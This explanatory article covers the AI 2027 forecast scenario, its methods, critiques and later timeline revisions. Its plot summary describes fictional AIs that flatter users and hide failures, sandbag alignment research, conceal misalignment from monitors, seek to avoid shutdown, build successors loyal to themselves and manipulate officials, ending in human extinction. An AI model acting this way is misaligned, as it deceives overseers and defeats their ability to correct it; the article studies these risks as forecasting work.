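# AI 2027: the AI Futures Project's scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence

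## What AI 2027 is, and the story up to the split

*AI 2027* is a fictional month-by-month history of artificial intelligence from mid-2025 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on 3 April 2025, along with supplements that explain the forecasts behind it. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of AI research until they produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays close behind for most of the story. In October 2027 a committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using a system that may be working against it, and the story splits into two endings, one for each decision.

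### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He worked on its governance team, where, according to a column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote internal reports on how the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for human-level machine intelligence, might unfold. He attributed his departure from OpenAI to "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (reproduced in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*). He told TIME that he feared both the catastrophes such systems might cause and the power they would give to whoever controlled them. Each of the scenario's endings takes up one of those fears.

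*AI 2027* is the sequel to *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. He started with a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as a continuation of the one before. He meant to continue until the story reached some final state, such as extinction or utopia. Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of *AI 2027*'s five authors, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote it and that the job limited what he could say in public, so the later years never appeared.

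The 2021 piece is also the team's main credential. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that models would reason by writing out intermediate steps, that governments would restrict exports of AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. Alexander also lists misses. Kokotajlo expected the American chip controls in mid-2024 and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022, and the wave of AI-written propaganda he predicted did not arrive. One good forecast is weak evidence that the next will be accurate, and Alexander conceded that the team might not "get as lucky as last time".

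In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Eli Lifland recalled writing the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard. Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy, joined around mid-2024. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, worked part-time on the computing power and security forecasts, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland said they wrote the scenario because plenty of people said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. A concrete story gives critics a particular step to dispute, and it keeps the attention of people who would not finish an abstract argument. The team also offered prizes for rival scenarios.

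The method was close to the one used in 2021. In the introduction to *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues say they repeatedly asked "what would happen next", one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a developing crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work.

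The team finished the race ending first, without having aimed for that outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a version that would still end well if two or three months of delay were too short to make the AI safe, but could not find geopolitical assumptions they believed in. The slowdown ending therefore depends on solving the technical safety problem within months.

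### What kind of prediction it is

The AI Futures Project offers AI 2027 as a forecast. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," it writes, and it says it is not recommending either branch, including the slowdown branch, which a reader could easily take for a plan. It disagrees with many of the characters' choices in both branches, although it thinks slowing down is better than racing.

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at one half, were later. The mode can fall well before the median when a distribution has a long tail, as it does if AGI might arrive in 2027 but might also take until 2050. Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication, and his co-authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s into the early 2030s. On Astral Codex Ten,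 Alexander called it an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The team kept 2027 partly because moving the story would have meant rewriting most of it, and it has revised its dates several times since.

Confidence also varies within the story. The chapters up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027, the authors allow that progress could be up to about five times slower or faster than they depict. Lifland says they tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AI turns out safe and whether the government steps in, and then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. They did not just choose the most likely event each month. A story built that way would always leave out an extraordinary event with a 3%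 chance of happening in any given month, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

AI 2027 drew many more readers than the team expected. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the scenario drew a lot of attention among AI researchers. Vice President JD Vance says he read it, and Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, cites this as a sign of how much influence such fiction has gained. Lifland was pleased by the attention but disappointed that so few good alternative scenarios followed. He thinks the title led some readers to fixate on the exact year.

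### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain's strategy is to automate its own research. In late 2025 it trains Agent-1 with about 200 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and tunes it to be especially good at helping AI researchers. By early 2026 the company's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI.

The AI Futures Project expresses this as an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that OpenBrain does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. At a multiplier of 10, it makes a year of algorithmic progress in 36.5 days. The multiplier accounts for everything that takes time, such as waiting for experiments to finish, but it covers only progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to compute, the processing power used to train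 and run AI. Compute keeps growing at its ordinary rate in this part of the story, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

With a high multiplier, the AIs also use up the available ideas sooner. Suppose the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year under human research. At 100x it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times, because within weeks the AIs would reach the diminishing returns that human researchers would have reached in five to ten years.

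| System | Arrives | Ability in AI research | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Fast at well-specified coding, poor at long tasks | 1.5x in early 2026, later 2x |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3x |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4x, then 10x by June |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better than any human AI researcher | About 50x |

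A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the coding of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This workforce only quadruples the pace of research, because progress also depends on having chips to run experiments and on judging which experiments are worth running. AI 2027 calls this judgment "research taste", and Agent-3 lacks it at first. OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 on open-ended research problems, and by June most of the human staff have little left to contribute. Agent-4 exceeds the best humans in research taste too. Its 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed, but a shortage of compute for experiments holds them back.

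Outsiders see little of this. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because tests suggest that if it escaped, it could copy itself onto other servers and survive there. Chinese spies still steal it within weeks. The public first gets access to a near-frontier model in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 and announces that it has achieved AGI.

Two technical advances in March 2027 make Agent-3 possible. The first is a training loop called iterated distillation and amplification. Researchers get better answers from a model, at great expense, by letting it think for a long time or running many copies of it at once. They then train a new model to reach those answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned this way. The second advance is a new way for the model to reason, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese". Language models of 2025 reason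 by writing text that people can read. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back into its own network. These could carry over a thousand times more information than text, but humans cannot read them directly.

Neuralese was a guess. As far as AI 2027's authors knew in 2025, no leading company used it in its best models. AI 2027 concedes that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, people would notice bad intentions much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

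### How Agent-4 comes to be misaligned

An AI is misaligned when it has goals other than those its developers tried to give it. OpenBrain sets out the intended goals in a Spec, a document of aims and rules. Real companies have similar documents, which OpenAI also calls a Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Agent-1's Spec combines broad instructions, such as helping the user and obeying the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. The company can train a model on this document but cannot look inside the model to confirm that the training worked. It has to judge the model by its behaviour, and a model could behave well either because it shares the Spec's goals or because it has merely learned what its graders like.

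AI 2027 describes a model whose alignment training at first succeeds. The model has learned to predict text and can imitate any sort of author, and alignment training settles it into one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. A much longer course of training then rewards it for completing difficult tasks, which gradually distorts that character. Its notion of honesty loosens until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie, and completing the task starts to outweigh the other virtues. At first, the model gathers information, acquires resources and impresses people in order to be a good assistant. These become goals in themselves because training wears down the reasoning that tied them to that purpose, since the reasoning takes computation and sometimes gets in the way.

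Training instills honesty least well because it can reward honesty only where somebody can check. On a machine learning problem with a clear answer, researchers can tell a true report from a false one. On most other matters, a claim that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one, so complete honesty does not produce the highest score.

Agent-3 comes out of this misaligned but not scheming against OpenBrain. It flatters users and covers up failures, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, which could mean that Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. But it gives little thought to its own long-term aims, and it makes some effort to align its successor to the Spec.

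Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through far more task training. Only a small part of that training is aimed at honesty, and its overseers can no longer follow its thinking. It ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It treats the Spec as a constraint to put up with, much as a profit-driven chief executive treats regulation. The copies of Agent-4 collectively understand that their goals differ from OpenBrain's and are willing to work against the company, which makes Agent-4 *adversarially* misaligned. It hides this from its overseers while it prepares to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec.

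AI 2027 had some real evidence for its early steps. OpenAI researchers had caught a model cheating its grading system during training, in part because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning, and Anthropic had produced a model that took biased actions because it expected them to earn reward. Both cases show training pulling behaviour away from what developers wanted, but neither comes near a lasting set of goals shared by hundreds of thousands of copies. AI 2027 acknowledges that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would acquire. Lifland told AXRP that he remembered giving the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Asked how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned at all, he said this was probably just the middle view among its members when they started. This part of the scenario has no explicit calculations behind it, unlike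 the forecasts of compute and of the speed of progress.

### The memo and the vote

In September 2027, circumstantial evidence builds up against Agent-4. Agent-3, which monitors the newer system, finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when noise disrupts their workings, as if they had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes that roughly indicate what a model is thinking about repeatedly flag deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. When the safety team builds models that scheme, OpenBrain's methods cannot reliably detect the scheming or train it away. Sceptics inside the company reply that the probes are prone to false alarms, and that the experiments with scheming models show only that a plot could go unnoticed, not that one exists. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, but the leadership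 hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns that Agent-4 exists. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

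The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one version of the story and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other, so two members changing sides would turn one outcome into the other. In the race ending, which the authors found more plausible, Agent-4 builds the more capable Agent-5, which wins the American government's trust. Agent-5 and its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart then design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with the more transparent Safer models, and a small American committee ends up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

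## How soon: the forecast, its critics and its record so far

AI 2027's dates depend on when an AI company gets a superhuman coder and how quickly superintelligence follows. The story puts the coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027. The team published a model of each step, but had nearly finished the story by March 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released the data central to the first model. The models therefore support dates that the team had already reached by judgment.

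### Two ways to date the superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its compute.

Their simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025, the horizon for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three and a half months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months.

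Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose about 1.5 working months. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised this to ten years on METR's scale. He did so because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work and the people timed on them were not the very best engineers.

Starting from 15 minutes, ten doublings reach 256 hours, slightly more than Jurkovic's threshold. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 45 months, until the end of 2028. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6, and all ten take about 29 months, until August 2027. Lifland gave each curve a 45% chance. Jurkovic gave the constant rate 50% and the accelerating one 40%, and both left 10% for a slowdown. Their main argument for acceleration was that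 an AI able to do one-month tasks may need few new skills for two-month tasks, whereas going from one-day to two-day tasks might require more.

The accelerating curve completes infinitely many doublings in 45 months, whatever horizon it starts from. The first *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months, and as *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The acceleration also makes the choice of threshold matter much less. Lifland's ten-year threshold takes about 16 doublings to reach. At a constant rate it comes 28 months after Jurkovic's threshold, but on the accelerating curve it comes less than eight months after.

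The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are ahead of their released ones. It also speeds up progress, since AI helps with research before it can take over the coding. Both forecasters' median dates from this method were in 2027.

Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, then adds the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. Lifland's estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, were 18 for handling longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, and about 15 for the remaining gaps, including speed, cost and anything he had overlooked. The total is about 42 months, which AI assistance shortens.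 His median by this method was December 2028.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that the team consulted, used the same method and got 2032. It allowed 18 months, three times Lifland's figure, for working without ready-made feedback. *Comments on AI 2027* contains the objection that forecasts of this kind have a poor history, because people keep discovering new gaps after AI crosses the old ones, and the reply that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding. Lifland allowed five and a half months for unknown gaps.

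### What the critics found in the code

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is the most detailed criticism of these models. It concentrates on the accelerating curve. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. The model allowed for uncertainty in most of its inputs but fixed the 10% reduction, even though that number affected the result more than almost any other.

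titotal also found little support for the curve in the data. With only 11 data points, very different curves fit about equally well. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's figures, and one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other reached a few months. Running the model's speed-up from AI assistance backwards gave another poor match. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about 66% faster than in 2022, when Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

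For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. They instead entered their own guesses for when AI would match the best humans, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the range the curve gave.

A graph in AI 2027 made the forecast look better supported than it was. It showed an accelerating curve that closely fit METR's data, and Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions of it alongside results for new AI models. No version of the timelines model had produced this curve. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the timelines model used 10%. The graph also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI models, which fit the curve badly.

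Lifland checked titotal's draft and agreed that the graph did not represent the model. He also promised to correct the account of RE-Bench and dropped an argument for acceleration that actually counted against it. The project paid titotal a $500 bounty. On the nanosecond test, Lifland replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also lower the probability of acceleration, because the case for it is stronger at long horizons.

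By then another reader, Peter Johnson, had prompted him to revise both methods. The revision treated the 10% figure as uncertain and took better account of diminishing returns in research. It moved his medians to February 2029 and March 2030, but he still gave a substantial probability to a superhuman coder by 2027. In December 2025 the team also disclosed a bug. The code had overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, which made the forecast date about nine months too early.

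The remaining disagreement is about what such a model is for. titotal wants a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of fitting data before anyone acts on it. Lifland and Jurkovic accept that theirs relies heavily on intuition, but think there is too little evidence to forecast any other way. titotal's findings show that the calculations added less to the authors' judgment than the graphs implied, but not that the date should be later, and titotal declined to offer a date of their own. titotal drew six curves to show the range of forecasts the data allow, and five of them reached at least Jurkovic's threshold by 2031.

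### The model that replaced it

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on 31 December, combined the timeline and takeoff forecasts in one simulation. In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then the choice of experiments, and then improves itself up to superintelligence. The time horizon now depends on effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms, rather than simply on the date, so a slowdown in investment also slows the predicted progress. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

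It kept METR's horizons as its measure of how close AI was to that point, but by August 2026 the team was openly dissatisfied with them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend should accelerate, which can change the forecast enormously. titotal had made much the same complaint a year earlier. The team now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

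### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) splits the remaining distance into three steps. For each, it estimates how many years human researchers would need without AI help or extra training compute, then divides that number by a progress multiplier that rises along the way.

| Step | Years for humans alone | Progress multiplier, start to end | Median time with AI |
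|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | About 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

The superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at both choosing experiments and coding them, and the superintelligent one far exceeds any human at both. When started from March 2027, the model gave a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, four months later than in the scenario. The 80% range ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

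The multipliers rest on thin evidence. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that writing code would go 100 times faster. They then estimated how far a company could exploit this by running smaller experiments, catching bugs and concentrating its chips on the best project, and arrived at a multiplier of about 5. The same procedure gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they found too high to believe, so they used surveys instead and got about 25. One survey had five respondents and another had eight, some of them the authors' friends.

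Many critics think the shortage of chips for experiments would hold progress back much more than it does for OpenBrain in the story, because even a million brilliant researchers would have to share the same chips. The disagreement is over a quantity called *r*, the number of times the value of AI research labour doubles when total research effort doubles. On the same hardware, each round of improvement comes faster than the last if *r* is above 1, and more slowly if it is below 1.

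Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of *r* is about 4. They suppose that it takes ten years of human effort to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and five more to make it as good as the best, which increases its value about fivefold. In those five years, total effort grows by 0.6 of a doubling and value by more than two doublings, a ratio of about 4. Tom Davidson, who had built an earlier model of takeoff, estimated *r* at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Erdil and Barnett, two researchers at Epoch AI, argued that *r* is probably near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data, so a burst of AI research would make algorithms less than ten times as efficient.

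Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that researchers differ greatly in how much they learn from the same chips. In their survey of eight people, the median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median ones. They see no reason for the gains to stop at the level of the best human. The reply answers the claim that any task AI cannot speed up must cap the whole process, since better experiments can produce faster progress even if each takes as long as before. But it doesn't establish how much better an AI's choice of experiments could get, and the short takeoff in AI 2027 depends on a large improvement.

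### The improbability of a long story

SE Gyges, another critic, objected that AI 2027 strings together so many specific events that the whole must be improbable. The arithmetic supports this, since twenty independent steps that are each 90% likely have only a 12% chance of all happening. Lifland answers that the exact sequence won't occur, but the detail is still useful because it shows how the general claims could play out.

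How much the objection matters depends on which steps the outcome needs. In the scenario, the progress multiplier eventually reaches 1,000,000, but Kokotajlo and Lifland note that events would go much the same if it levelled off at 1,000. The exact month of a theft or a product release matters even less. Both endings require AI to automate research and then improve far faster than people can follow. The race ending also requires that the AI be misaligned and escape detection. These are far fewer steps than the scenario describes, but all of them are disputed.

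### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published that February. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. For example, in AI 2027 the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

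They averaged the results by category and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered those figures a worse guide. In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

The revenue prediction was a clear success, with OpenAI reaching about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The authors also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track, including that AI agents for everyday errands would appear in mid-2025 and struggle to find users while coding agents took off. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than predicted, which the authors now attribute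 mainly to having overestimated its effect at the start. They found no sign that any company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before AI 2027 came out.

The result for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph.

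Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that these horizons describe real work. He compared AI 2027's curve with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as the companies' actual ones. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were also too long, by factors of 33 and 41. Lifland had expected such a gap, so he converted six months of real work into ten years on METR's scale, but this factor of 20 was apparently too small.

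At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred a later range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow.

### How the authors' dates moved

The forecast dates moved later for most of a year after publication, then moved earlier. The milestone also changed, so the dates are not strictly comparable. The "automated coder" milestone is reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

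| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder in 2029 | Automated coder in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

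In January 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified how its forecasts had changed, in response to what it called common misunderstandings. By April the team was moving back towards its original dates, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median more than a year earlier.

The largest change followed METR's early November report on Anthropic, which had given METR unusual access. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for what its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

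In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All six now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

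They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027, close to the August date in the story. Extending the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027, but it is later if the runs must also match the much smaller speed-up of May 2026. These methods are not independent, since most of them rely on data about one company over a few months.

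Davidson's own estimate of *r* had been much lower. He accepts the shorter timeline but is less sure what follows. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of chips would cancel any gain from more AI labour. The shortage could still limit progress later, which he always thought more plausible. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks more computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. He also points out that METR measured only AI research. Sceptics of a fast takeoff have long argued that getting from AI research to superhuman ability in every field would require data that AI companies cannot quickly collect, and METR's report has no evidence on that step.

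## Arms-race pressure and the race ending

If AI research speeds up as sharply as AI 2027 supposes, a company a few months ahead could soon be years ahead. In the scenario, that prospect creates arms-race pressure. The US and China each accept risks they would otherwise refuse, because each expects that holding back would give the other decisive power.

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* points out that the arms-race pressure depends on two assumptions. The first is that a small lead in AI ability will become very large once AI automates research, and the second is that this larger lead will give one country a decisive advantage over all the others. The reviewer is unsure of both, partly because new AI weapons would have to contend with the existing balance of nuclear deterrence, but concedes that belief in such an advantage could alone start a race.

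### How the gap between the two countries changes

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has 12% of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, older chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. Its leader has long preferred manufacturing to software, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that China can no longer ignore the race, and he begins to nationalise AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and most of the country's new chips go to a guarded complex at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

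Chinese spies already pass on OpenBrain's research ideas. The weights of its models are harder to steal because they fill a file of several terabytes on well-protected servers. Chinese intelligence expects to get only one chance before OpenBrain tightens its security, so it passes up Agent-1 to wait for a better model, and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. It uses an insider's credentials to get into 25 servers, each of which sends out 4% of the file, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in traffic. The theft takes less than two hours.

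The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. The tighter security that follows weakens OpenBrain's safety work. The Defense Department requires clearances for everyone working on the models, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access because of fears that they might become whistleblowers.

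By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. It has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent's AIs make its algorithmic research 10 times as fast, while OpenBrain's make it 25 times as fast, so OpenBrain's lead grows each month by 15 months of ordinary progress.

This can happen even if the delay between the companies stays constant, because the same delay represents a larger difference in ability as research accelerates. OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent in August is roughly where OpenBrain was two months earlier. With equal resources, DeepCent would reach 25 in October and stay two months behind. It is likely to fall further back because it has half as many chips and the United States has tightened its export restrictions. Multiplying each delay by OpenBrain's speed during it gives a rough measure of the difference in ability.

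| Date in the story | DeepCent's delay | OpenBrain's multiplier over that time | Lead in ordinary algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | About 1.5 | About 9 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 10, rising to 25 | About 3 years |
| November 2027 | 3 months | 25, rising to 50 | About 10 years |

Between the first and last rows, the delay halves while the lead grows more than tenfold. A government that expects to fall so far behind has a reason to act before it happens. In August, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. The White House draws up plans to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American rivals, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute to 50%. It also asks the Pentagon how it might attack Chinese data centres. American diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but the government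 prefers to extend its lead, and China's overtures lead to no agreement.

### The two refusals to stop

In the October debate over Agent-4, opponents of a pause point out that DeepCent is only two months behind. A pause could give China the lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue.

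A month later, China offers the treaty, with unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. DeepCent is now three months behind, and the Chinese leader fears that the United States could use AI to bring down his government. His own safety researchers have also frightened him by arguing that the AIs are misaligned. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them, and the race continues.

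The argument from October does not justify this second refusal. A pause by OpenBrain alone would let DeepCent catch up in about two months if it followed OpenBrain's path, whereas a pause by both sides would preserve a lead of any size as long as both complied. Some cheating would be tolerable in the short run because research needs so many chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret cluster with 5% of the previous compute could do research only about 5% as fast, although over a longer period the side better at hiding chips would gain.

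The reasoning of OpenBrain's leaders would rule out a pause whatever the size of their lead, because stopping looks too dangerous when the lead is small and unnecessary when it is larger. The country that is behind has the most reason to want a treaty, but it needs the country ahead to agree. A lead helps with safety only if its holder is willing to give up time to slow down, and the amount needed depends on how long the safety work takes. In the other ending, the committee slows down with the same two-month lead because its members fear misalignment and face heavy public pressure.

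The Inference Magazine review calls the American response in the story "extremely unrealistic". The Oversight Committee is "jubilant" at the chance to beat China decisively, but the reviewer argues that great powers try to keep competition from escalating to nuclear brinkmanship, and that anything that might undermine deterrence would frighten both governments. Each would want to verify the other's abilities and have its own verified, since even a false impression of an approaching advantage could provoke an attack.

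This is a good objection to the committee's mood, but by November Agent-5 is influencing its members' judgment. It hides the evidence that would make them stop and promises them victory. The scene therefore shows little about how officials would respond to arms-race pressure alone.

The team's tabletop exercise produces more varied behaviour. Players begin in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, cyberattacks occur in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. In other games, the governments barely react and the leading company takes power. The players are not actual heads of state, and the exercise cannot test whether China would attempt the theft, because play starts after it.

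### How Agent-5 uses the rivalry

After the October vote, OpenBrain adjusts the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 then begins designing Agent-5 and faces the same problem its developers had of giving a more capable successor the right goals. Its many copies can do far more work on this than OpenBrain's ten or so human specialists could. Its own goals are too muddled to copy, so it gives Agent-5 a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 can do most of this work openly, because aligning an AI to Agent-4 takes very similar research to aligning it to the Spec.

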